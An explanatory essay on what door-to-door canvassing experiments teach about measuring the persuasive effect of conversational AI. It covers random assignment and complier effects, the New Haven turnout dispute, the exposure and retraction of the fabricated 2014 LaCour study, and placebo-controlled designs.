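# What door-to-door canvassing experiments teach about measuring the persuasive influence of conversational AI

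## How canvassing experiments work and how they first earned trust

Door-to-door canvassing experiments measure how much a conversation changes what a person thinks or does. Researchers randomly choose some people from a list of voters, send canvassers to talk with them at home, and later compare their votes or opinions with those of the people who weren't chosen. Experiments on conversational AI measure the same thing with a chatbot in the canvasser's place.

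Canvassing researchers have worked on that question for longer. Their method earned trust through studies of voter turnout. It lost much of that trust in 2015, when the journal *Science* retracted a celebrated study of doorstep persuasion, and recovered through better design, open data and replication. Experiments on AI persuasion now face many of the same problems, so it helps to know in some detail how canvassing researchers dealt with them.

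### Random assignment

Someone who talks to a canvasser on Saturday and votes on Tuesday might have voted anyway, and nobody can observe the same voter both with and without the conversation. Comparing people who had the conversation with people who did not doesn't help much, because those who answer the door or the phone differ from those who don't. They are older, for instance, and vote more regularly.

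Random assignment gets around the problem. A computer draws names from the list to form a treatment group, and the rest serve as the control group. If the list is long enough, the two groups will be similar in age, party and past voting, and in traits nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the only plausible cause.

Where the treatment happens also matters. A field experiment delivers the treatment in ordinary life and measures its effect separately. A survey experiment does both within one survey, for example by having participants talk with a chatbot halfway through a questionnaire. Survey experiments are cheaper and easier to control, but the participants know they are in a study and have agreed to pay attention.

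*Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, a review of the literature, traces field experiments in politics to the political scientist Harold Gosnell in the 1920s. Their modern use began with Alan Gerber and Donald Green, then both at Yale University.

### The New Haven experiment

Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, reported on an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. They randomly assigned households with one or two registered voters to personal visits, phone calls, up to three postcards, some combination of these, or nothing. The group that got nothing was by far the largest, with 10,800 voters. Canvassers visited over four weeks, and a commercial phone bank called in the last three days. The messages were all nonpartisan and appealed to civic duty,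 neighborhood solidarity or the closeness of the race.

After the election, Gerber and Green looked up the voters in official records, which show who voted but not for whom. These records suit experiments unusually well. They cover everyone on the original list, including people who never opened the door, so almost nobody drops out of the study. The officials who keep them don't know which voters researchers sent canvassers to see. Voters who want to please a canvasser can't distort the results by falsely claiming to have voted. The records also cover earlier elections, so researchers can check whether the groups were alike before the treatment.

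Turnout was 2.4 percentage points higher among people assigned to a visit than among those who were not. This is the intent-to-treat effect (ITT), the average difference between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control, whether or not anyone reached them. It understates the effect of a conversation, because most people assigned to a visit never spoke with a canvasser. Imai (2005) reanalyzed the same data in *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?* and counted 2,686 voters assigned only a visit. Canvassers spoke with 756 of them, a contact rate of 28 percent.

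Three symbols are enough to get from one quantity to the other. Let Z be 1 for a person assigned to a visit and 0 for a person in the control group. Let D be 1 for a person who has the conversation, and Y be 1 for a person who votes. Then:

- ITT = (average of Y where Z = 1) − (average of Y where Z = 0)
- contact rate c = average of D where Z = 1
- CACE = ITT ÷ c

The complier average causal effect (CACE) is the average effect on people who receive the treatment when assigned to it. It equals the intent-to-treat effect (ITT), which is the difference between the full treatment and control groups, divided by c, the share of people whom canvassers can reach. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of reachable and unreachable people, although nobody can tell which members of the control group would have answered the door. A visit that never happens changes nothing, so the whole difference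 must come from the reachable share: ITT = c × CACE + (1 − c) × 0. In New Haven, 2.4 points divided by 0.28 is about 8.6 points. Gerber and Green's published estimate was 8.7, and rounding can account for the gap.

The division is valid only if nobody in the control group receives the treatment and one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behavior, as it might when a canvassed woman reminds her husband to vote. Assignment must also affect the outcome only through the conversation. Giving the treatment group an extra political survey before the election would break that rule, since the survey itself might prompt people to vote.

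Dividing by a low contact rate also magnifies error. Imai pointed out that with a contact rate near 25 percent, a five-point bias in the ITT becomes a bias of about 20 points in the CACE. Chance error grows in the same proportion. To measure the effect of a conversation equally precisely, an experimenter who reaches 28 percent of the treatment group needs roughly 13 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.28²) as one who reaches everyone.

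In chatbot studies, the exposure rate is the counterpart of the contact rate. When researchers pay participants to chat, nearly all of them do, so the ITT and the CACE are nearly equal. The estimate then measures the conversation's effect on people who have it, but it doesn't show how many would have it without being paid.

### The dispute over telephone calls

The visits raised turnout, but the phone calls apparently did not. Gerber and Green estimated that taking a call lowered turnout by about five points. They concluded only that they had no evidence of a benefit. Even so, campaigns were spending heavily on phone banks, and the result was surprising enough for others to look at it closely.

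Kosuke Imai, then a graduate student at Harvard, examined the data that Gerber and Green had made available. Some of the problems he found were clear errors in the experiment. When he sent Gerber and Green a draft, they checked their files and discovered that the phone bank had mixed up one of their two lists with a list for another experiment in nearby West Haven. Some New Haven voters had received a call asking them to donate blood. Gerber and Green posted corrected data on their website, retracted some of their numbers and replaced the main table.

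Imai went further and argued that the random assignment itself had failed. Among people in single-voter households, 42 percent of those assigned to receive a call had voted in the previous election, against 47 percent of the control group. He then used a statistical model to predict people's assignments from their age, party, ward and past voting, which should work no better than chance if assignment was random. By his calculation, the imbalance in the postcard assignment would arise by chance about once in 300 million tries, and the imbalance in the corrected data about once in 2 billion.

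Imai also objected to the comparison groups. Gerber and Green had compared everyone assigned to a call with everyone not assigned to one, though many people in both groups also got visits or postcards. Imai wanted to compare people assigned only to a call with people assigned to nothing. Both choices are defensible. The broader comparison uses far more of the data, but it assumes that a call has the same effect whether or not someone has already had a visit.

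Imai no longer trusted the random assignment, so he replaced the experimental comparison with matching. This method pairs each person who took a call with untreated people of similar age, party, household size and voting history, then compares the two groups' turnout.

| Analysis of the New Haven data | Phone calls | Personal visits |
|---|---|---|
| Gerber and Green, as published in 2000 | −4.7 (2.3) | +8.7 (2.6) |
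| Imai, same approach, narrower groups | −11.6 (6.6) | +13.9 (3.8) |
| The same, with corrected data | −3.1 (5.9) | +12.9 (3.9) |
| Imai, matching, corrected data | +6.5 (3.2) | +9.2 (2.1) |

*Effect on turnout among people reached, in percentage points. Standard errors, which indicate the likely size of chance error, are in parentheses.*

The result for visits held up under every analysis, but the one for calls depended on the analyst's choices. In the narrower groups, there were too few data on calls to settle much. One estimate was −3.1 with a standard error of 5.9, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 8.

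### How the dispute was resolved

Gerber and Green (2005) replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings*. They reported that their original conclusions held after they fixed the processing errors, and that Imai's analysis contained statistical and computational mistakes. Their new and much larger telephone experiment again found no benefit from brief calls.

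Much of their defense rested on having assigned households to groups, whereas Imai's test treated each voter as a separate draw. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, illustrates the problem with get-out-the-vote messages, which go to a household even though the outcome is measured for each person. Two people who share an address tend to share a party and an age bracket, and they always share a ward. They are also assigned to the same group, so a test that counts them as two independent draws misjudges how much imbalance chance will produce.

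Hansen and Bowers, a statistician and a political scientist who had taken no part in the original exchange, checked whether the telephone assignment looked random. In *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies* (2008), they simulated a million random assignments of the New Haven households to phone calls and compared them with the real one. On the main background variables, about 92 percent of the simulated assignments were at least as unbalanced as the real one. With hundreds of combinations of those variables added, the figure was 53 percent. The real assignment therefore looked like a random one. They also showed that a test of the type Imai had used can give far too many false alarms when it has too many variables for the number of households. In a subsample of 100 households, a version designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gave one 37 percent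 of the time.

A larger experiment provided the best test of the remaining issue, matching. In *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment*, Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2005) assigned 60,000 people in Iowa and Michigan to get-out-the-vote calls before the 2002 election and kept more than 1.8 million as controls. They selected only one voter per household, which removed the clustering problem. Callers reached 42 percent of the treatment group. The experimental estimate of the effect on those people was close to zero, at 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5.

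The researchers then analyzed the data as if they had never randomized. Comparing people who took the call with people who did not gave an effect of 6.2 points. Adjusting for age, sex, location and voting in two earlier elections reduced it to 2.7. Matching was no more accurate than this adjustment, even though more than 90 percent of the people reached had an exact counterpart among the untreated on every recorded characteristic. People who answer the phone and listen to a stranger differ from those who do not in ways that a voter file does not record, and some of those differences also make them more likely to vote. Arceneaux and colleagues added that matching may do better in other settings. Two of the three had a stake in the outcome, but they posted their data and files for anyone to check.

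Imai found real errors that the original authors had missed, and correcting them made the record more accurate. But his explanation of the telephone result and his estimate of a large positive effect did not hold up. In *Getting Out the Vote*, a short account of the dispute for policymakers, Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun report that the New Haven data ultimately showed a clear effect for visits and no discernible effect for calls.

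All of this depended on Gerber and Green sharing their data, and on which variables the shared files contained. Imai noted that his file did not show which voters lived together, so he could not have run the household-level test that later settled the matter. The public version that Hansen and Bowers used included that information.

The episode also illustrates the difference between a reproduction, which reruns the analysis on the same data, and a replication, which repeats the study with new participants. FORRT's *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, an entry in a public atlas of repeated studies, lists Imai's article as a reproduction of the New Haven experiment and Gerber and Green's 2005 reply as a replication. The reproduction revealed the phone bank's mistake, but it took the replication to show that brief commercial calls do little, because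 further work on the 30,000 New Haven voters could not have established this.

Preregistration guards against a different weakness by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, exclusions and planned analyses before they know the results. Much of the New Haven argument was about such decisions, including which voters belong in the control group. When analysts make these decisions after seeing the data, readers have to wonder whether a different result would have led to a different choice.

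### What hundreds of turnout experiments add

Researchers have since run enough turnout experiments to average their results. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen pooled 240 American experiments from a collection by Green and Gerber, separating high-profile even-year general elections from quieter contests such as primaries and local races. In the general elections, a conversation with a canvasser raised turnout by 3.1 points on average, a call from a volunteer by 2.3 and a call from a paid phone bank by 0.7. All three effects were larger in the quieter contests, where a conversation with a canvasser raised turnout by an average of 4.6 points.

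The New Haven experiment therefore ranked the methods correctly, but its estimates of their effects were probably wrong. Its 8.7-point estimate for canvassing is almost three times the later average for general elections. Its telephone estimate was too low, though the true benefit of a paid call is much closer to zero than to Imai's 6.5 points. A single experiment can miss by that much even with tens of thousands of participants and an excellent outcome measure.

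Mann and Haenschen also warn against comparing a CACE with an ITT, an easy mistake because turnout studies report CACEs for visits and calls but ITTs for mail. Canvassers usually reach 25 to 30 percent of the people on their lists. At 28 percent, an effect of 3.1 points per conversation comes to less than 0.9 points per person assigned. Letters that put social pressure on people to vote raise turnout by 1.4 points per person assigned in the same kind of election, so canvassers would have to reach more than 45 percent of their list to do better. For paid calls, Mann and Haenschen cite a contact rate that fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. At 6 percent, a phone bank gains less than one vote for every 2,000 people it tries to call. The same care is needed when comparing the effect of a completed chatbot conversation with that of an advertisement that most people ignored.

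Even this body of evidence is incomplete. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential election years. Journals tend to reject studies that find no effect, and campaign organizations often keep their results private to hide a failure or protect an advantage. Mann and Haenschen cannot tell whether the missing studies would raise or lower the averages. They urge journals to accept experiments based on their plans, before anyone knows the results.

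### Why attitudes are harder to study than turnout

Turnout researchers could settle public arguments about their mistakes largely because officials had recorded who voted. But no office records what people think about immigration or abortion, and the secret ballot hides whom they voted for, so a researcher who wants to know whether a conversation changed someone's mind has to ask that person.

Surveying people about their views brings back problems that the voter file had removed. Many people don't answer surveys, and those who do may differ between the treatment and control groups. Suppose a canvasser annoys voters who disagree with her, and they then ignore the follow-up survey. The remaining treatment group will look more favorable to her cause than the control group, even though she persuaded nobody. This problem, called differential attrition, can also hide a real effect. People who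 do respond may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Answers are also noisy, because the same person may rate the same policy differently from one week to the next.

The cost of surveys makes these problems worse. In a turnout study, adding 10,000 people to the control group costs little because it only adds lines to a file. In a study of attitudes, the researcher has to find and question each person. Low contact rates already call for very large samples, and when only a fraction of those people answer the survey, the remaining sample may be too small to detect any plausible effect of a conversation.

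Attitude data are also harder to check than turnout data. Anyone who doubts a turnout result can, in principle, check it against the official list of who voted, but survey answers exist only in the files of whoever collected them. The study that *Science* retracted in 2015 was about attitudes.

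## How the 2014 canvassing study was exposed and retracted

### What LaCour and Green reported

In December 2014, *Science* published "When contact changes minds" by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, who had moved to Columbia University since co-authoring the New Haven experiment. They reported that a doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted if the canvasser was gay.

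The design seemed to solve most of the problems with studying attitudes. LaCour said he had recruited registered voters in Southern California for a panel survey, which is repeated with the same people, and had paid them to take part and to refer friends and relatives. Canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center then visited randomly chosen households. They talked about same-sex marriage at some doors and, as a placebo, about recycling at others, so that LaCour and Green could compare people who had answered the door in each group. The surveys had 50 questions, mostly on other subjects, so that respondents would not connect them with the visit.

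LaCour and Green reported that a few days later, support for same-sex marriage had risen by about 0.48 points on a five-point scale, relative to the recycling group. They compared this to turning Midwesterners into New Englanders. After nine months, they said, the effect of straight canvassers had almost disappeared, while that of gay canvassers had grown to 0.77 points. They also reported that people who had talked about marriage with a gay canvasser had warmed to gay men and lesbians by 10.6 points more than the recycling group on a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, and that these people's housemates had changed their minds too.

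The survey's reported response rates were also remarkable. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), the report that exposed the study, noted that over 12 percent of invited voters had supposedly joined the panel and that nearly 90 percent of them had answered again later. The report described the effects as lasting more than a year, although the last survey in the *Science* article came at nine months.

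### From a failed pilot to a retraction request

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to build on it. Broockman had seen early results in 2013 and tried to work out what such a survey would cost. Paying some 10,000 people about $100 each came to $1 million, which almost no graduate student could raise. Most of the survey firms he approached said they couldn't do the job.

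Early in 2015, Broockman and Kalla used LaCour's public data to plan their own experiment. They were surprised by how little people's answers changed from one survey to the next and by how high the response rates were. They put their doubts aside and launched a pilot in Miami on May 6.

They invited 13,878 voters, and about a week later only around 100, or 0.7 percent, had signed up. At that rate, recruiting 10,000 people would take about 1.4 million invitations, compared with about 83,000 at LaCour's 12 percent. On May 15 they contacted the firm they believed had run his survey to ask about its methods and to reach the employee they thought had helped him. The firm didn't know the project, had never employed anyone by that name, and said it couldn't do much of the recruitment LaCour had described.

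Broockman and Kalla went back to the data that day, found several patterns that real survey answers shouldn't show, and told Green. He suggested further tests, one of which revealed another problem. On May 16 they brought in Peter Aronow, a Yale political scientist and statistics expert, and Kalla found the national survey that the first round of answers seemed to come from. The next day they sent Green a report with all their code. He agreed that the paper should be retracted unless LaCour could produce evidence to the contrary.

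Green then told them that LaCour, when confronted, had confessed to falsely describing at least some details of the data collection. *Science Magazine officially retracts study on gay equality canvassing* (Akpan, 2015) reported that he had confessed more broadly to falsifying the data, but LaCour publicly stood by his results. On May 19, four days after the call to the survey firm, Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and Broockman, Kalla and Aronow posted their report.

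### The statistical checks

Broockman and colleagues began by rerunning the main analysis of LaCour's second experiment, a smaller follow-up to the first, and got exactly the published effect of 6.8 points on the feeling thermometer. The study passed this ordinary reproduction because the calculations were correct and the problem was in the survey answers.

The most telling check was on the baseline answers, which people gave before any canvassing. Broockman and colleagues suspected that these came from the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national survey that had asked the same thermometer question and whose data LaCour was known to have. They compared the two datasets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which calculates the share of people in each dataset at or below every score from 0 to 100. Its result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares at any score, so a D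 of 0 means the distributions are identical.

| Survey compared with LaCour's baseline | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CCAP, whole country | 0.0087 | 0.48 |
| CCAP, California only | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| Miami, 2015 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 0.28 | below 0.001 |
| American National Election Studies, 2000 to 2004 | 0.25 to 0.28 | below 0.001 |

*Thermometer ratings of gay men and lesbians. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between two random samples from the same population.*

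The gap between LaCour's baseline and the national survey was less than one percentage point at every score. Two random samples of the same population would differ by at least that much about half the time. But LaCour had not described a national sample. He said his voters lived in parts of Los Angeles County that had backed a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008, and that many had joined through friends or family. If anything, they should have resembled the survey's Californians more than the country as a whole, yet the gap between his baseline and the Californians was about seven times as large.

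LaCour's two experiments also matched each other (D = 0.0139, p = 0.85), although he said he had recruited for them in different parts of the county. Answers to the marriage question were similar too, with 32 percent of people in one experiment and 34 percent in the other choosing the answer at one end of the scale. People who gave the same answer on marriage had a similar spread of thermometer scores in both experiments.

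The answers in the follow-up surveys also looked too consistent. Feeling thermometer answers are especially noisy, since few people have a settled sense of the difference between 62 and 70. Yet in the control group of the second experiment, the correlation between the baseline and each later survey was 0.96 or 0.97, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicts the later one perfectly. The correlation in the first experiment was even higher, at 0.998, but LaCour had an explanation for that. An early draft of the paper mentioned that the on-screen slider started at the person's previous answer.

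When answers did change, the changes were small and followed a bell curve too closely. In a real survey of any size, a few people misread the scale, click carelessly or change their minds dramatically, which produces large jumps such as 90 to 10. None of the 3,160 follow-up answers in the second control group differed from the person's baseline answer by more than a modest amount of random noise would explain.

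Real people also favor round numbers, a habit known as heaping. At baseline, 231 of the 1,203 people in that control group, or 19 percent, answered exactly 50. In the next survey only 34 of 1,039 did, and the number later fell to 23 and then 20. Meanwhile, the number answering exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38.

Broockman and colleagues rejected the possibility that a change in the survey's format explained this, such as a new slider that made it harder to land on 50. If the later surveys had shared a new format, their answers should have resembled each other at least as closely as they resembled the baseline. Instead, each later survey was closer to the baseline than to any other later survey. Once a person's baseline answer was known, their answer to the second survey did not help predict their answer to the third.

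The changes from baseline were also nearly unrelated to each other, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. This is odd because random error in a baseline answer affects both changes. Suppose a woman whose usual answer is about 60 happens to answer 70 in the first survey. She will probably answer lower in the second and third, so both changes will be negative. If all three surveys contain the same amount of random error and nobody's real opinion moves, the correlation between the two changes will be 0.5. A correlation near zero is what we would expect if the baseline answers contained no error.

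Finally, the voters whom canvassers had supposedly reached had about the same baseline ratings as those they had missed. In the treatment groups of the first experiment, the average was 59.9 among people who spoke with a canvasser and 58.2 among people with no contact. In the second experiment, the averages were 58.1 and 60.4. Chance could easily account for both gaps. In a real experiment the two groups usually differ, though not always on every opinion, so this similarity was weaker evidence than the rest.

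Broockman and colleagues acknowledged that no single irregularity was conclusive, but they argued that many had appeared together and that one very simple procedure would produce them all.

### Making the same data by hand

The procedure is to take genuine answers from an old survey, call them the baseline, and create each later survey by adding random noise. Scores below 0 are then set to 0, and scores above 100 are set to 100. The table shows this for six people with invented but realistic first answers.

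| Person | Baseline | Noise | Second survey | New noise | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +7 | 57 | −10 | 40 |
| B | 50 | −4 | 46 | −8 | 42 |
| C | 50 | +11 | 61 | +4 | 54 |
| D | 4 | −8 | 0 | +2 | 6 |
| E | 98 | +5 | 100 | +9 | 100 |
| F | 75 | −9 | 66 | +2 | 77 |

Even with six people, most of the warning signs appear. Half of them chose 50 at first and none did afterward. D is at exactly 0 and E at exactly 100 because the noise pushed them past the ends of the scale. Nobody's answer changed by much. The correlation with the baseline is 0.97 in the second survey and 0.98 in the third, but the two sets of changes are almost uncorrelated with each other. Anyone with the old survey would also find that the baseline matched it perfectly. If the forger then tossed a coin to decide whom to record as reached by canvassers, those people would on average have the same opinions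 as everyone else.

The arithmetic also works for the full dataset. LaCour's baseline scores had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of about 28.5 points. Broockman and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 8.4. Ignoring the cutoffs at 0 and 100, the correlation between the baseline and a later survey should then be:

28.5 ÷ √(28.5² + 8.4²) = 0.96

The correlation between LaCour's baseline and third survey was 0.959. If each later survey is the baseline plus independent noise, the correlation between two later surveys should equal the product of their correlations with the baseline. For the second and third surveys, that product is 0.972 × 0.959 = 0.932, and the correlation in LaCour's data was 0.931. When Broockman and colleagues applied this noise-adding procedure to the whole national survey, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could not distinguish the result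 from LaCour's third survey (D = 0.033, p = 0.22).

The cutoffs had misled Broockman months earlier, in late 2014, when he tested whether the changes followed a bell curve. The test indicated that they didn't, but he had forgotten about people like D and E, whose noise gets cut short at the ends of the scale.

A forger can invent a persuasive effect just by adding a few points to the treatment group's later scores. The usual checks will not catch this, because the groups will be alike at baseline, the forger can choose the dropout rates, and the analysis will be correct. In 2013, Alexander Coppock, then a graduate student at Columbia, went through LaCour's code at Green's request and praised the analysis. He told Bartlett (2015), in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, that researchers learn to look for a colleague who slightly changes a disappointing number, but that wholesale fabrication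 is much harder to defend against.

A more careful forger could have avoided most of these mistakes by keeping some answers at 50, adding a few large jumps and making people who answered the door slightly different from those who did not. The checks can expose crude fabrication, but a dataset that passes them may still be fabricated.

### The retraction and LaCour's reply

*Science* published a warning about the paper on May 20, as Retraction Watch (2015), a news site about withdrawn research, reported, and retracted it on May 28. McNutt (2015), in *Editorial retraction*, writing as the journal's editor-in-chief, gave three main reasons:

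- LaCour had misrepresented the survey incentives. His attorney confirmed that nobody had received the cash payments described in the paper.
- He had named three sponsors, including the Ford Foundation, and his attorney confirmed that this was untrue as well.
- He had not produced the original survey data, so nobody else could confirm the findings.

McNutt also mentioned the statistical irregularities, but she did not say LaCour had made up the data. She relied mainly on facts that he had conceded or nobody could dispute. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not.

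LaCour answered the next day with a 23-page essay. According to the news site iMediaEthics, he apologized for misrepresenting the incentives and funding, and said he had raffled off Apple computers, tablets and iPods instead of paying people. He maintained that the study was sound. He argued that the Miami pilot had failed because Broockman and Kalla hadn't recruited people through referrals as he had. He also accused his critics of acting unethically by investigating him in private and bypassing peer review.

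LaCour's main statistical argument was that Broockman and colleagues had compared his baseline with the wrong variable in the national survey and then altered that variable to improve the match. He wrote that the two distributions were clearly different when the correct variable was used. Broockman and colleagues had changed the variable, by counting missing answers as 50, but they had disclosed this and explained that it was common practice. If they had picked the wrong variable by accident, it would be a strange coincidence for it to match LaCour's data to within one percentage point at every score. His objection also did not affect most of the other evidence, because the vanished heap at 50, the unrelated changes and the missing outliers are all visible in his own file alone.

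The original data could have settled the matter. LaCour wrote that he had destroyed them because UCLA's rules required it, but Bartlett found that the policy required destroying only information that identified participants. LaCour had earlier told Green that he deleted the data by accident. He also said he had run the surveys through Qualtrics, an online survey service. Bartlett noted that anyone with access to the account could have seen within a few clicks when the surveys were sent and completed. LaCour posted screenshots from Qualtrics, but none showed those times.

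The evidence that LaCour did not collect the data as described is very strong. It comes from several independent sources, and he never provided the one thing that would have rebutted it.

### What registration could have prevented

The *Science* article said that both experiments had been registered with EGAP, the network of field researchers, before they began. *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage*, a UNC reading list, links to an "advance registration" with EGAP but gives no date.

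A separate entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials is dated, but it was made too late to serve as preregistration. LaCour (2015), in *When Contact Changes Minds*, registered the study on January 24, 2015, six weeks after *Science* published it and almost 20 months after the supposed canvassing. The entry includes the finished abstract, with its results. LaCour listed the planned number of observations as 9,507 people and 59,207 completed interviews, a total that nobody could have known in advance.

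The entry also dates the UCLA ethics board's approval of the research to May 7, 2013, about three weeks before the first survey. Bartlett reported that the board in fact reprimanded LaCour for not seeking approval in advance and approved the survey retroactively.

Even a proper preregistration offers little protection against invented data. A forger doesn't need to search for a favorable analysis, because he can register a hypothesis and then make up numbers that confirm it. Registration could have helped only indirectly, by putting checkable facts on record before the study began. If LaCour had been required to name the survey firm, attach its contract and list his grants, a co-author or editor could have called the firm, as Broockman and Kalla did in May 2015.

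Posting data in a public archive also doesn't mean that the archive has checked it. The latest version of LaCour's public dataset, *Political Persuasion and Attitude Change Study* (LaCour, 2016), now carries both a notice linking it to a retracted publication and a statement that the archive has not checked the material.

### Ten years later

In interviews for Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Broockman said, "The hero here is open data." Exposing the study did require two public datasets. LaCour's own file contained the strange patterns, and the national survey, which was not generally available, turned up only because another researcher had posted a copy with his own data for an unrelated article. But LaCour's file had been public for months before anyone exposed it. Broockman and Kalla noticed oddities early but looked harder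 only after a failed attempt to repeat the survey, and then a phone call. The file also didn't show which canvasser had visited which voter, so they could run few useful checks on the treatment group, where the supposed effect was.

Green worked only from the cleaned files that LaCour gave him. He told Retraction Watch in 2015 that he had taken care not to analyze the original data because his own university had not approved the research, and that failing to verify them was a serious error. In his collaborations since then, teams rather than one person collect and analyze the data, share and date their research materials, and write code that runs from the original inputs to the final results. He also no longer supervises doctoral students from other universities.

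Criticizing published work is still risky for researchers. In December 2014, friends and advisers mostly told Broockman to keep his suspicions to himself, because a young researcher could gain little by attacking a famous study. He posted some of his evidence anonymously on a message board for political scientists, and the moderator deleted it. Ten years later, he told Retraction Watch that many people's first instinct is still to criticize whoever raises a problem. That reaction makes open data less of a safeguard, because someone has to be willing to examine the files and report what they find.

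Broockman and Kalla differ a little on how much has improved. Broockman believes that political science, psychology and economics have largely accepted open data, plans written in advance and adequate sample sizes. Kalla still sees resistance, especially to advance plans and to samples large enough to detect realistic effects, because researchers need to publish to keep their jobs.

Broockman and Kalla agree that fraud is not the main threat to research. Broockman would not list it among his top five concerns and worries more about researchers who drop inconvenient data or depart from their plans. Kalla worries more about sloppiness. He and Broockman check each other's code, expecting to find honest mistakes, and they continued to do so in their next study, the Miami experiment that grew out of the failed pilot.

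## The design that made canvassing experiments reliable again

LaCour's article described a panel survey, a placebo conversation about recycling and a long questionnaire mostly on other subjects. These were good ideas whether or not he carried them out, and Broockman and Kalla used all of them in Miami. But researchers still did not clearly know how much each one helped. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) worked this out in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* for four practices: a placebo conversation, a survey before the treatment, several questions instead of one, and online surveys of people from a known list. In some examples, using all four together cut costs by 98 percent.

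### Why the traditional design fails

In a traditional experiment on attitudes, researchers take a list of voters, send canvassers to a random half, and later telephone everyone for a seemingly unrelated survey. Usually only one question in the survey measures the attitude being studied. Broockman and colleagues found 12 political science experiments that could have used all four practices, and eight of them used none.

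The trouble starts at the door. Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points, but canvassers reach only 20 percent of the treatment group. The difference between the full groups is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 point. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the number of survey responses needed to detect a difference d is roughly:

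N = 7.85 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 3,100 responses, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 78,500. Broockman and colleagues round these up to 3,200 and 80,000. The effect shrinks in proportion to the contact rate, so the required sample grows with the inverse square of that rate. An experiment that reaches a fifth of the people needs 25 times as many responses as one that reaches everyone.

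Then few people answer the survey. Telephone response rates in the United States are typically below 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, canvassers have to try to reach 400,000 voters for the researcher to survey 40,000.

| | Everyone reached | 20% reached | 20% reached, 10% answer the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | 5 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Survey responses needed | 3,200 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
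| Voters canvassers try to visit | 1,600 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Canvassing, at $3 per attempt | $4,800 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Surveys, at $5 per response | $16,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $20,800 | $520,000 | $1,600,000 |

A more general formula helps in comparing designs. Let N be the number of people in the experiment, half in each group, and σ² the variance of their answers. Let c be the contact rate and r the share who answer the later survey. The variance of the estimated CACE, the effect on people who receive the treatment when assigned to it, is then approximately:

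4σ² ÷ (N × c² × r)

The 4 comes from comparing two groups of N/2 people. The c² appears because the researcher divides the difference between the groups by c, which divides its variance by c².

Finally, researchers using this design know little about people's opinions beforehand. In one experiment that Broockman and colleagues cite, commercial and official data explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in people's preferred presidential candidate. Adjusting for those data would reduce the required sample by only 0.5 percent. The data would also be almost useless for checking whether survey respondents in the two groups had started out with similar views.

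### The placebo conversation

A canvasser can record who opens the door in the treatment group, but in the traditional design nobody knows who in the control group would have opened it. The analyst therefore has to include everyone, even though most of them never had a conversation and only add noise.

Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, adapted the placebo from medicine. Canvassers visit both groups, but deliver the message being tested to one and talk to the other about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researcher then compares only the people in each group who opened the door. A placebo in a drug trial keeps patients from knowing which treatment they got, but here its main purpose is to identify the people canvassers can reach.

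With a placebo, the variance becomes:

4σ² ÷ (N × c × r)

The formula now has one fewer factor of c. In the 20 percent example, if everyone reached answers the survey, the researcher needs 16,000 visits and 3,200 survey responses, which costs $64,000 instead of $520,000. Canvassers have to visit both groups, but they still make fewer visits in total whenever the contact rate is below one half. The saving on surveys is larger because the researcher doesn't need to survey anyone who didn't open the door.

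Nickerson tested the idea in Denver before the 2002 primaries. Environmental activists encouraged some households to vote and others to recycle, and left a third group alone. Rain canceled two days of canvassing, and many volunteers didn't show up. Canvassers reached only 283 people with the voting message and 273 with the recycling message, about 17 percent of those they tried to reach.

| Comparison in Denver | People in the analysis | Estimated effect on turnout | Standard error |
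|---|---|---|---|
| People reached with each message | 562 | 8.6 points | 4.1 |
| Voting group and no-visit group, only in areas canvassers worked | 3,398 | 13.2 points | 10.0 |
| Voting group and no-visit group, all areas | 11,080 | 17.7 points | 18.2 |

The smallest comparison was by far the most precise. Including ten thousand more people added nothing useful because canvassers had spoken to so few of them.

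A placebo must reach the same kinds of people as the treatment, it must not affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people must drop out of both groups. The first two conditions can conflict. Nickerson imagines testing a political documentary with the romantic comedy *Shakespeare in Love* as the placebo. The comedy won't change anyone's politics, but the people who finish it may be quite different from those who finish the documentary. A second political documentary would attract a more similar audience, but might change their views too.

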